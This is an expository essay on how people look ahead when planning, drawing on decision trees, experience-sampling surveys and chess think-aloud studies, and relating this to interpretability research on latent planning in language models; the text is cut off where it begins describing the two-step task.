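# Human look-ahead in planning and what it suggests about planning inside AI models

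## What look-ahead means, for people and for models

Look-ahead means representing possible later steps, or their outcomes, before choosing the present step. A chess player has looked ahead if she leaves a pawn alone because she sees that taking it would lose her a bishop two moves later. Planning means choosing a course of action by considering where possible actions would lead. It depends on look-ahead, but a person can also picture later steps and then ignore them when choosing. Psychologists have studied both since at least the 1940s, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move.

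More recently, researchers who study language models (the AI systems that write text, such as ChatGPT and Claude) have begun to ask whether the models also look ahead. One reason is that people look ahead when they plan, and language models produce text that seems to need planning, such as coherent stories and working code, so perhaps a model also represents later steps while producing the present one. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites psychology in support of this inference, then tests the idea on models that solve block-stacking puzzles.

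Researchers define "planning" differently. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, requires that a person mentally simulate the consequences of possible actions and select the one with the highest expected value. Men and colleagues define planning as formulating a series of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. A system could meet that definition without looking ahead, by taking whatever step looks good at each moment and happening to reach the goal.

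### A small decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of situations and the actions that lead from one to the next, branching at each choice. Take a game of two moves. The player first opens a left door, which pays 5 coins, or a right door, which costs 2. Behind each door are two more, and the player opens one of those to finish the game. There are four ways to play:

| First door | Second door | Total |
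|---|---|---|
| Left (+5) | +1 | 6 |
| Left (+5) | +3 | 8 |
| Right (−2) | 0 | −2 |
| Right (−2) | +12 | 10 |

A greedy choice is one that takes the step that looks best now, ignoring later steps. The greedy player compares +5 with −2, goes left, takes the 3 coins and ends with 8. A player who looks two moves ahead scores each first door by its own payoff plus the best payoff that can follow it. That gives 5 + 3 = 8 for left and −2 + 12 = 10 for right, so this player goes right despite the initial loss and ends with 10. Planning depth is the number of steps a player considers before choosing, including the immediate one, so the greedy player has a depth of one and the other player a depth of two.

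If the right-hand prize were 9 coins instead of 12, the best total on the right would be 7, both players would go left, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. To detect look-ahead, an experimenter needs a task in which the far-sighted first step differs from the greedy one. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe such an experiment. Participants moved through a network of linked positions, winning or losing something at each move, and could do best only by accepting large losses to reach later gains. They considered several possible sequences of moves but stopped exploring those that looked unpromising.

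Dropping a branch of the decision tree like this, without exploring it further, is called pruning. A player of the door game who prunes at the first sight of a loss never discovers the 12 coins. She may look two steps down the left side and still finish with 8 coins, the same as the greedy player. A single number for someone's planning depth can therefore hide differences in how far they search each branch.

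### Why nobody searches the whole tree

A tree with K options at each of N steps contains K^N sequences. The door game has 2² = 4. Three options over five steps give 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which a person could write out by hand, and three options over fifteen steps give 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907.

A rough conversion into thinking time shows how quickly searching the whole tree becomes impractical. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which people simulated future states one by one, at roughly 800 milliseconds per state. The five-step tree contains 363 situations after the starting point (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), so visiting each one once at that pace would take about five minutes. The fifteen-step tree contains about 21.5 million, which would take 199 days nonstop. Other recordings show much faster sequences of brain activity, with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, but even at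 that speed the larger tree would take about ten days.

Computers run into the same growth, only later. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, relied on a form of pruning that stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. That rule never discards the best move within the part of the tree the program searches, whereas pruning at the first loss can, as the door game shows.

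A planner can also save effort by stopping the search after a few steps. The planner then needs an estimate of how good things are at that point, which can come from experience. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss a scheme called "plan-until-habit", in which a person simulates forward to a certain depth and then uses stored values for the rest, so that a single decision can combine look-ahead and habit.

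### Four things people call thinking ahead

On a wet morning, a commuter hopes the day will be quiet and thinks the rain will last until ten. She works out that the bus would reach the station after her train had left, while the bicycle would get her there soaked but on time, so she takes the bicycle. On another wet morning, she takes the bicycle without working anything out, because it has worked well before.

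The hope is an instance of prospection, which is any thinking about the future, including wishes, predictions and plans. In *A taxonomy of prospection*, Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2014) use the word for the ability to represent what might happen in the future, and note that researchers have applied it to activities as different as predicting one's own feelings and remembering to run an errand. A person can therefore spend a lot of time on prospection without planning much.

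Her estimate about the rain is a prediction, which can be right or wrong and which she could make even if she had nothing to decide. When she compares the bus with the bicycle, she simulates steps before acting, and this is the activity that matters for planning. When she chooses the bicycle without thinking, she relies on a cached value, which is a stored estimate, learned from experience, of how good an action or situation is. She can use it without simulating the future.

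Cached values cause the most trouble for research on planning because they can produce far-sighted behaviour without any look-ahead at the moment of choice. Suppose a newcomer to the door game opens doors at random and stores the average total that follows each first door. Left will average 7, halfway between 6 and 8, and right will average 4, halfway between −2 and 10, so her stored values favour left at first. If she keeps trying both sides and learns to pick the better second door each time, the averages of her later rounds will approach 8 for left and 10 for right. She can then choose the first door with the higher stored value. She opens the right door, pays 2 coins and ends with 10, as the player who looked two moves ahead did, without considering the second door until she reaches it.

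If both players are told that the 12 coins are gone, the player who simulates the second step goes left on the next round, while the player who relies on a cached value keeps going right until enough bad rounds have lowered that value. Researchers often use a laboratory game called the two-step task to look for a related difference in how people respond to a reward.

Even an immediate adjustment doesn't prove that a person looked ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, the successor representation, in which a person stores which situations usually follow from a given one and combines this with what those situations are now worth. A player who had stored "the right door leads to the 12-coin door" could use that knowledge about the future to react at once to the news that the coins were gone, without stepping through the sequence of doors.

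### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Between the text going in and the probabilities coming out, the network computes a great many intermediate numbers. These are its activations: the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, set out how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes through a stack of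 layers. In each layer an "attention" component brings in information from other positions in the text (earlier ones only, when the model is writing), and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at its own position. Leaving out some technical detail, the rule for each layer is

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain in later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

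A model that produces one token at a time isn't necessarily greedy, just as a person who speaks one word at a time isn't. The activations that produce the next token could also hold information about a token ten places later. Internal planning, which some papers call latent or implicit planning, happens in a model's activations and isn't written out in its text. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read a plan that appears there, but internal planning is harder to find.

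*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes an example that works like a two-step decision tree in words. A model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the article comes first, and the right article depends on the noun after it. "A" is far more common in English than "an", so a model that went by frequency alone would write "a" and then couldn't grammatically continue with "accountant". Writing "an" suggests look-ahead but doesn't prove it, since a model might have learned from many similar sentences that "an" tends to follow talk of financial records, which would be the counterpart of a cached value.

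Hanna and Ameisen set a strict standard for planning. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. They say "The capital of Texas is Austin" would probably fail this standard. A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", but it hardly needs Austin to write "is". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which a model plans if it organises its intermediate computations to support coherent text over a long range. A model could do that without representing any particular later word, so it could meet this definition and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

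### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, saved the activations at the line break, and noted which rhyme word each model then wrote at the end of the second line. They trained a probe on 1,000 couplets to predict that word from the saved activations, and tested it on 200 others. They used a linear probe, the simplest common kind, which multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability for each candidate word.

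If the probe does well on the couplets it hasn't seen, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. A sufficiently flexible probe can even succeed by memorising its training examples. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the scores. If the first probe gets 80% on the real labels and the second gets 75% on random ones, the 80% is weak evidence. A probe may also predict later tokens when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no plan.

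An intervention is changing a network's activations to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers can delete a piece of information. If a probe has found that some property lies along a direction w in the activations h, they subtract the part of h that points that way:

h_new = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so only the first number changes. Researchers can also use activation patching, in which they save some of the model's activations from one text and paste them into the same place while the model processes a different text.

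The couplets show that information can be readable in a model's activations with little effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. When they replaced the line-break activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The swap did almost nothing in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which still took their rhyme from the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of error running from 48% to 78%, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with the other two models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that changing features only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

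Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that if deleting a piece of information doesn't change the output, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. If the output does change, the deletion may have damaged something else. A swap that produces a predicted new rhyme is more convincing than a deletion that just makes the poem worse, because accidental damage would rarely produce that exact word.

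Psychologists mostly study planning by writing a candidate procedure as a computer model, fitting it to people's choices and checking how well it predicts them, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain. A simpler method is to ask people what they are thinking about. Psychologists cannot copy a partly formed plan from one person's brain into another's.

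## What people report thinking about in daily life

When psychologists interrupt people at random moments and ask what they were thinking about, about three answers in ten concern the future. *Pragmatic Prospection* (Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen, 2016), which some research on language models also cites, offers one explanation. It argues that people think about the future mainly to guide what they do, and only secondarily to predict what will happen. For example, someone in the path of a hurricane can't stop it but can prepare by buying bottled water.

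The theory divides this kind of thinking into two stages. People first picture a wish coming true, which makes them optimistic. Then they consider the obstacles and how to get past them, and become more cautious. Baumeister and his co-authors wanted to reconcile two findings that seemed to conflict. People who predict their own futures usually expect to do better than others. Yet in the experiments in *Fearing the Future* (Monroe and colleagues, 2017), people who had just written about their future selves, or reworded sentences about the future, preferred safer investments and trusted others less than a comparison group did. If there are two stages, people asked for a prediction may answer while they are still in the first, and people who think about the future for longer may reach the second.

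Later experiments with 3,213 people in the United States and Norway fit that order. People who had to answer quickly were more optimistic about their own futures than people who had to wait before answering. But the delay may have made people less optimistic without any planning. Waiting seemed to make people more realistic only if they had a fairly accurate idea of how things turn out for others, and a person can use that knowledge without planning any steps.

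Picturing success is different from planning for it, and may even interfere with planning. Baumeister and colleagues describe a study in which graduating students who often fantasised about a great job sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less over the next two years.

### Do planners work backward?

Baumeister and colleagues also theorize that people plan by identifying the outcome they want, then working backward from it to the present. They introduce this idea with the words "we assume" and cite no experiment for it.

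Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked students to imagine it was two in the afternoon and plan how they would get ready for a dinner date at eight. Some had to plan backward from the last step, some forward from the first, and the rest however they liked. On average, the 179 women in the study expected to be ready 32 minutes before the date if they planned backward, 40 minutes before if they planned forward, and 44 minutes before if they planned however they liked. This last group's estimate was closer to the forward planners', which suggests that people don't naturally plan backward, but an expected finishing time is only indirect evidence of the order in which someone thought of the steps.

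Whether people plan forward from where they are or backward from a goal may depend on the task. In a decision tree with three options at each of two steps, a person searching forward might have to visit twelve situations (3 + 9) to find the one that holds a prize. A person who starts from the prize passes through only one situation on the way back to the start. Forward search takes fewer steps when many starting points lead to a few endings. *Why people predict backward or forward* reports six studies in which people learned which emojis tended to follow which others, then chose actions to reach a rewarded emoji. Their choices fitted backward prediction when there were more later emojis than earlier ones, and forward prediction when there were fewer.

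Predicting forward or backward can help people look ahead, but it doesn't require stepping through the whole sequence. The researchers' model of backward prediction is a mirror image of the successor representation, so their participants may have just learned which emojis usually came before the reward and used that.

### Interrupting people during the day

The figures on how often people think about the future come from experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at random times during daily life and ask about that moment. In a study published in full in 2020, Baumeister, Vohs and other researchers sent 492 American adults six text messages a day for three days, each linking to a short survey about the person's most recent thought. They received 6,686 reports, half of them within about eight minutes of the message. They also analysed 2,361 reports that one of them had collected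 from 34 people over fourteen days for a different project. *Prospective memories in the wild* (Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili, 2022) describes an independent study in which 250 people received six messages a day for five days.

| What the thought was about | Three-day study | Fourteen-day study | Rummel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past only | 3.8% | 6.2% | 6% |
| Present only | 40.1% | 68.0% | 47% |
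| Future only | 14.2% | 25.8% | 32% |
| More than one of these | 17.4% | not an option | not an option |
| No particular time | 24.4% | not an option | 15% |

Much of the difference between the columns probably comes from the answer choices. People in the fourteen-day study had to pick past, present or future for every thought, even one that had nothing to do with time. People in the three-day study could pick more than one, and 29.6% of their thoughts involved the future. About half of those thoughts also concerned the present.

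*Pragmatic prospection is linked with positive life and workplace outcomes* (Eubanks, Reece and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure, with about two in five thoughts focused on the future. The three-day study did find 39.1%, but only among thoughts with some connection to time. Across all thoughts, the share is closer to three in ten.

In all three data sets, thoughts about the future alone outnumbered thoughts about the past alone, by roughly four to one in the first two and five to one in the third. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016), published before the full results, had put the ratio at two or three to one. But the samples are narrow. All the Americans came from Chicago, nearly half of those in the three-day study were college students, and the median age in Rummel and colleagues' study was 23.

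Most of this thinking is about the near future. In the three-day study, where people could tick more than one period, 51% of thoughts about the future concerned later the same day, and only 14% concerned anything more than a year away. Rummel and colleagues found that 59% of future thoughts concerned the next 24 hours and 5% the next year or beyond. These figures measure distance in time, which is different from planning depth, since a person might think through eight steps for tonight's dinner but think about retirement without planning any.

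*Conversational Time Travel* mentions a diary study in which people made a note whenever they realised they were thinking about their future. They recorded an average of 59 such thoughts a day. The sample was very small, and the method misses any thoughts people don't notice having.

### How much of it is planning

Baumeister and colleagues wrote in 2016 that 75% of thoughts about the future involved planning, relying on the three-day study, which was still unpublished. The published figure is 74.1% (1,446 of 1,951 reports), so their claim describes the data accurately. These planning thoughts made up about 22% of all thoughts.

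It is less clear what people meant when they ticked "planning". They could tick any number of descriptions for a thought, and "what you hope to do" and "what you hope will happen" were each ticked about 45% of the time. The researchers suspected that much of the planning was simple, and wondered whether people would count a thought like "I should stop on the way home to buy milk". Having that thought is remembering an intention, and it becomes planning only if the person weighs the stop against something else.

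Rummel and colleagues had people choose one of six descriptions for a future thought. On average, 25% of a person's future thoughts were mainly about planning to do something and 20% were mainly about a plan made earlier, for a total of 45%. The most common choice, at 29%, was mentally simulating a future event. The 45% and the other survey's 74% could both be right, because someone who pictures tomorrow's meeting while deciding what to say there could tick both boxes in that survey but only one in Rummel's.

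Many everyday thoughts about the future may be recalled plans. About half of the future thoughts in Rummel and colleagues' study came to mind spontaneously. *Spontaneous and deliberate future thinking* presents evidence that such thoughts are often ready-made: they tend to concern the next few days, and in one experiment people rated them as more rehearsed than thoughts they called up on purpose. A person who recalls on Tuesday a plan she made on Sunday is thinking about the future, but she may have finished comparing her options on Sunday.

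### Plans that work, and the steps they omit

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a cue, as in "if it is Monday at eight, then I will go for a run." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which such plans improved people's success at reaching goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. A more recent analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. In one early experiment, four-year-olds had to keep putting pegs into a board while a talking clown tried to get them to play. Those with an if-then plan for dealing with the clown stuck to the job much better than those without.

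These plans seem to work partly by making further thought unnecessary. Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that once the plan is made, the cue controls the action. The runner looks ahead when she makes the plan, and on Monday at eight she may go without thinking about it further. Someone who watched her only on Monday couldn't tell her planned run from a habit. Making a plan can also reduce thoughts about the future. Baumeister and colleagues describe students who had intrusive thoughts about their unfinished goals until they made if-then plans for them, even though they had done none of the work.

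The evidence that people who habitually plan do better in general is weaker. Eubanks and colleagues asked 1,541 full-time workers to rate how much they imagine outcomes, set sensible goals, make plans and adapt them. The ratings correlated with life satisfaction at 0.29, but this fell to 0.06 once the researchers controlled for personality, income and other background factors. They point out that such controls can remove real effects, for instance if planning helps people earn more. Still, all the answers came from one survey, which can't show that planning made anyone more satisfied.

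People also tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. This is called the planning fallacy. Wiese and colleagues attribute part of the error to planning itself, because people imagine a smooth sequence of steps and leave out interruptions, competing demands and minor steps. Breaking the task into smaller pieces has helped in some studies and not in others, and asking for a more detailed plan has sometimes made the predictions even more optimistic. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that planners start with a prediction based on their wish that everything will go quickly, and don't adjust it enough.

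Someone can therefore look several steps ahead and still misjudge the outcome, because her mental plan has fewer steps than the real task. We can't conclude from a late finish that she failed to look ahead, or from a long list of steps that she saw the important ones.

### Why these reports can't measure depth

Surveys that ask people to classify their thoughts during the day show how often people think about the future and what those thoughts concern, but they don't record how many steps a person considered or whether they compared alternatives. For example, one person at work might be deciding whether to go home by way of the pharmacy or the supermarket, working out which will close first and whether she can still catch her bus. Another might have just remembered to buy milk. Both may tick "future", "later today" and "planning".

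The message also comes at a random moment, when people will seldom be making a choice. And the three-day study told people to count anything within five minutes of now as the present. A driver picking a lane for the next junction would have been thinking about "the present", and so would a speaker working out how to end her sentence. If people noticed look-ahead over a few seconds at all, they would have reported it as thought about the present, so the 29.6% is almost no evidence of how common it is.

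Researchers can count the steps in a written plan. In Wiese and colleagues' study, the women planning for the dinner date listed 11 to 13 steps on average, depending on the group. But they had been told to write a detailed plan, had an on-screen timeline to fill in, and could think of the steps one at a time. The count doesn't show how many steps they would have considered before choosing what to do first on an ordinary Saturday. To measure that, a researcher has to know what choice a person faces and where each option could lead, which is much easier to work out for a chess position than in daily life.

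## Chess players and problem solvers thinking aloud

Chess is useful for studying look-ahead because a researcher can list every legal move and often work out which one is best. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) describes experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943 with players ranging from club members to world champions. He showed each player an unfamiliar position, usually from a real game, and asked them to choose a move as if in a tournament while saying every thought out loud, including any that later turned out to be wrong. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote everything down by hand.

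The psychologist Karl Duncker had already used thinking aloud to study how people solve mathematical and practical problems. Someone who thinks aloud keeps her attention on the problem and says her thoughts as they come, whereas in introspection people observe their own thinking and describe it. The method assumes that she can put the important thoughts into words, and that talking doesn't change them much. De Groot doubted that either assumption holds completely. He trusted a transcript as evidence of what a player had considered, but he didn't assume that she had considered nothing else.

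### How far ahead the players looked

Researchers measure depth in chess by counting half-moves, which are single moves by one side. If a player considers taking a knight, her opponent's recapture and her own next capture, she has looked three half-moves ahead. Each half-move is one step in the decision tree, so the number of half-moves equals the planning depth.

De Groot found that stronger players did not calculate deeper, contrary to what he had expected. In the position he used most, the deepest line each player mentioned averaged 6.8 half-moves for five grandmasters, or a little over three moves by each side, and 6.6 for five experts, who were strong Amsterdam club players. The grandmasters still chose far better moves. Four of the five would almost certainly have won the game from there, while all five experts missed the chance to win.

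De Groot had only five players in each group, and their deepest lines ranged from 3 to 10 half-moves, so he could easily have missed a real difference. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players at four skill levels. Class A and Class B are the two levels below expert.

| Study | Players | Average depth (half-moves) | Deepest line, averaged over players |
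|---|---|---|---|
| de Groot | 5 grandmasters | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| de Groot | 5 experts | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Gobet | 12 masters | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Gobet | 12 experts | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Gobet | 12 Class A | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Gobet | 12 Class B | 2.9 | 6.1 |

De Groot didn't calculate average depths. The psychologist Dennis Holding later estimated them by dividing the number of positions a player mentioned by the number of times the player started again from the position on the board. This method overestimates depth when a line branches. For one of Gobet's players it would give 4.3, while Gobet's own count gives 3.7.

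In the Swiss sample, average depth rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 points of chess rating, roughly the gap between one skill level and the next. Only the difference between masters and Class B players was statistically reliable, and the length of players' deepest lines didn't differ reliably between levels. The longest line, at 23 half-moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that the player searched so far because he couldn't judge the position until it had become a very simple endgame.

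*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) gives top players' maximum depth as 6.8 to 9.1 "moves". These are the half-move figures in the table, so the depth in full moves is about half that.

Looking far ahead didn't help players who never considered the right first move. One of Gobet's experts talked for 13 minutes, mentioned 52 positions and looked up to nine half-moves ahead. He considered eight first moves but not the winning one, which gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. De Groot found that many of his weaker players never mentioned that move either. Gobet's masters spent more of their effort on a few good candidates. They examined an average of 3.2 first moves, compared with 6.5 for Class A players, and were more inclined to go back over the same move several times in a row.

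### What a master sees in five seconds

De Groot thought masters owed this advantage to experience, which lets them see quickly what matters in a position. To test the idea, he showed people positions for between 2 and 15 seconds and asked them to reproduce the board from memory. The former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot, who described himself as a weak master, each scored 93% of the available points. An expert scored 68% and a weaker club player 51%. In one five-second test, Euwe also picked out the only winning move.

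In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether masters have better memories in general. They showed a master, a Class A player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then had them rebuild it. When the 24 to 26 pieces came from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

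Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, groups of pieces that a player perceives and remembers as single units. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only a few items in short-term memory. If a master can recall 20 pieces but has room for only about five items, each item must contain about four pieces. A scrambled board has few familiar groups, so nearly every piece must be remembered as a separate item.

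The researchers also filmed the players copying a board that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. When a player placed several pieces after a single glance, each piece usually followed the last within two seconds. Pauses were longer when the player looked at the board again before placing the next piece. The researchers therefore treated pauses of two seconds or more in the memory test as gaps between chunks. The study had only three players and a few scrambled boards, so its exact numbers are less certain than the contrast between real and random positions.

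Chunks can help a player choose a move because she may have learned which moves tend to work when a certain group of pieces is on the board. A move that comes to mind this way resembles a choice based on a cached value.

### Do experts search deeper or recognise more?

Herbert Simon and his colleagues argued that recognition accounts for most of the difference between strong and weak players. Holding argued that strong players win mainly by searching more and judging the resulting positions better. Both sides accepted that players use search and knowledge but disagreed about how much each contributes.

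Chess masters still play well when they have little time to search, which suggests that their skill doesn't depend mostly on search. Gobet cites experiments with speed chess in which masters' moves lost little quality. Simon and Gobet also studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, with much less time for each move. His results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments.

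Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that the speed-chess study relied on the judgements of two grandmasters, which hadn't separated masters from much weaker players even at normal speed. They used a computer to check hundreds of grandmaster games and found that serious errors were more common in fast games than in slow ones. Even fast games leave some time for look-ahead, so good results under time pressure don't show that masters rely on recognition alone.

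In 1996, Trevor Robbins and colleagues gave chess players a second task while they chose moves in tactical positions. A task that stopped them from silently talking to themselves made no difference. Tapping out a pattern on a keypad made their choices worse, and producing random letters made them much worse. Strong and weak players suffered about equally. If recognition let strong players choose with little effort, they should have suffered less. But the keypad and random-letter tasks also interfered with people's memory for positions they had just seen, so they may have disrupted recognition as well as search.

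Another way to separate the two is to test chess players on a puzzle where chess patterns are useless. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025) gave 25 strong chess players and 25 psychology students the Tower of London, in which people move balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement. The chess players solved 98% of the problems and the students solved 72%. This suggests that the players were good at look-ahead in general, but chess may not be the reason, since people who are already good at look-ahead may be more likely to take up the game. An earlier study that limited thinking time found no difference between players and non-players.

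The measured difference in search between stronger and weaker players depends heavily on the position. Campitelli and colleagues think de Groot missed a difference in depth because he compared players on a single, fairly simple position. Gobet estimates that in that position, a player who could judge the resulting positions correctly needed to look no more than nine half-moves ahead to see that White was winning. With more complex positions, Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players searched much deeper. The depth, speed and number of positions they recorded for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. Campitelli and colleagues mention a grandmaster who looked up to 40 half-moves ahead.

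*Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) also reports that grandmasters and international masters search faster than experts and Class A players. But it supports de Groot's overall conclusions, and its results fit what recognition theories predict.

### A ceiling on search

Some researchers have proposed that search improves with skill only up to a point. Neil Charness found that average search depth rose by about 0.5 half-moves per 200 rating points among players up to expert level, and suggested that it levels off among the best players. Pertti Saariluoma's figures suggest that search declines among the best players. In tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, masters examined an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 and searched less deeply.

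Gobet proposes that players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which lets them search faster and deeper. Later they also learn how good typical positions are, so they can stop searching sooner. This resembles the "plan-until-habit" scheme, because the better a player's stored values are, the fewer steps she needs to simulate.

But the strong masters in Campitelli and Gobet's study, who faced more complex positions, didn't stop sooner. Their stored knowledge may not have been enough to judge a line early. If so, the ceiling on search depth may apply only to positions that top players can evaluate after a few moves, and we could infer little from a grandmaster's low depth figure about how far she could look ahead if she had to.

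In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to Holding, Gobet and Simon (1998) argue that search and recognition also work together. In their account, a player recognises a pattern, which suggests a move. She imagines the position after that move, recognises a pattern in it, and gets an idea for the next move. The more patterns she knows, the less effort each step takes. Saariluoma found that when players could force checkmate in two ways, masters usually chose the more familiar one, even though it took more moves. They were looking ahead, but experience had suggested which line to follow.

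In Gobet's study, rating explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. After he accounted for average depth, maximum depth and the number of positions examined, rating still explained 18%. So the amount of search was only part of what made stronger players better. Gobet thinks recognition probably explains some of the rest, but he didn't measure it.

### Planning in pieces, and out of order

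Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used think-aloud transcripts to build computer programs that solve problems in the way people do. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* includes a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT.

The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0, and 1 carries over. The next column adds L + L + 1, which makes R odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G, perhaps with a carried 1, gives R, so R is greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9. One solver worked out that R was odd, then decided that G must be even because 5 + G had to be odd. He had overlooked the possible carry, and in the solution G is 1.

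Newell and Simon turned think-aloud transcripts into diagrams of what the solver knew at each point, with a new branch whenever the solver returned to an earlier point and tried something else. Gobet did the same with his chess players' transcripts. In these diagrams, people follow one line for a while, back up and start again, covering only a small part of the tree of possible moves.

One method Newell and Simon described is means-ends analysis. A person compares her situation with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference. If she can't take that action yet, making it possible becomes her next goal. Someone who wants to hang a picture needs a nail in the wall, and for that she needs a hammer, so she goes to the shed. She has represented two later steps before taking the first, but she worked backward from the goal and never considered most of the other things she could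 have done.

Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth found a less orderly kind of planning in *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979). They gave people a map of an imaginary town and a list of errands too long for one day, which included collecting medicine for a dog, meeting a friend for lunch and seeing a film at one of several times. People thought aloud as they planned. Someone might rank the errands by importance, notice two shops close together, schedule an errand for the middle of the afternoon, and then change the whole route because of it. People didn't settle the overall route before the details, or plan the day in order from start to finish.

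Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called this opportunistic planning, because a person makes whatever decision looks useful at the time, whether broad or detailed. In their computer model, many small routines added decisions to a shared record, where any other routine could use them.

Planning depth is hard to define for a plan built this way. If someone has fixed the first errand and the sixth but nothing in between, she has looked six steps ahead in one sense but only one step in another. This problem is harder to see in chess because each reply depends on the move before it, which encourages people to work through a line in order. Errands can be done in many orders, and a person can leave gaps to fill in later.

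### What thinking aloud leaves out

De Groot listed several reasons why a transcript is incomplete. Some steps never reach awareness, some go by too fast for speech, and some don't come as words. Players also left out ideas they had already recognized as mistaken, although he had asked them to include those. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and chess journalist, began one session with polished remarks that avoided any judgement of the position.

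These omissions could distort the comparison between strong and weak players. Chase and Simon thought that a player's first perception of the board is too fast to describe accurately, and probably unconscious. If grandmasters recognise more, they may also leave more unsaid, which could partly explain why they and the experts reported similar depths. Alexander Alekhine, the world champion at the time, gave little more than a summary of his thinking. His deepest reported line was five half-moves, shorter than the deepest lines of three of the five experts. De Groot assumed that Alekhine had filled in much of the rest by intuition.

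Talking can also change people's thinking. Most of de Groot's players said it slowed them down, and he believed it made them more organised than usual. Euwe hardly minded, but the grandmaster Salo Flohr kept slipping back into silence. The reported figures could be too low because players skipped steps, or too high because speaking made them more methodical than they would be in a game.

People may also make up reasons for a choice afterwards without realising it. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. Thinking aloud leaves less room for this because people speak while they are still deciding, but a chess player may already favour a move when she starts to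 explain it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's summary of de Groot's work, players typically narrow the choice to two moves and then spend most of their argument convincing themselves that one is better. A player who recognises a good move at once and then checks it could talk through the same eight half-moves as a player who finds it only by searching, and a listener couldn't tell which of them had needed the search.

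## Telling look-ahead from learned habit: the two-step task

The two-step task, unlike a chess position, includes a chance event after which habit and look-ahead favour different choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task, and many later studies have used it or a variant.

### How the task works

The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time. Symbol B does the reverse. The 70% outcome is called a common transition and the 30% outcome a rare one. Each screen shows two more symbols. The player picks one of them and either wins money or gets nothing, and then a new trial starts.

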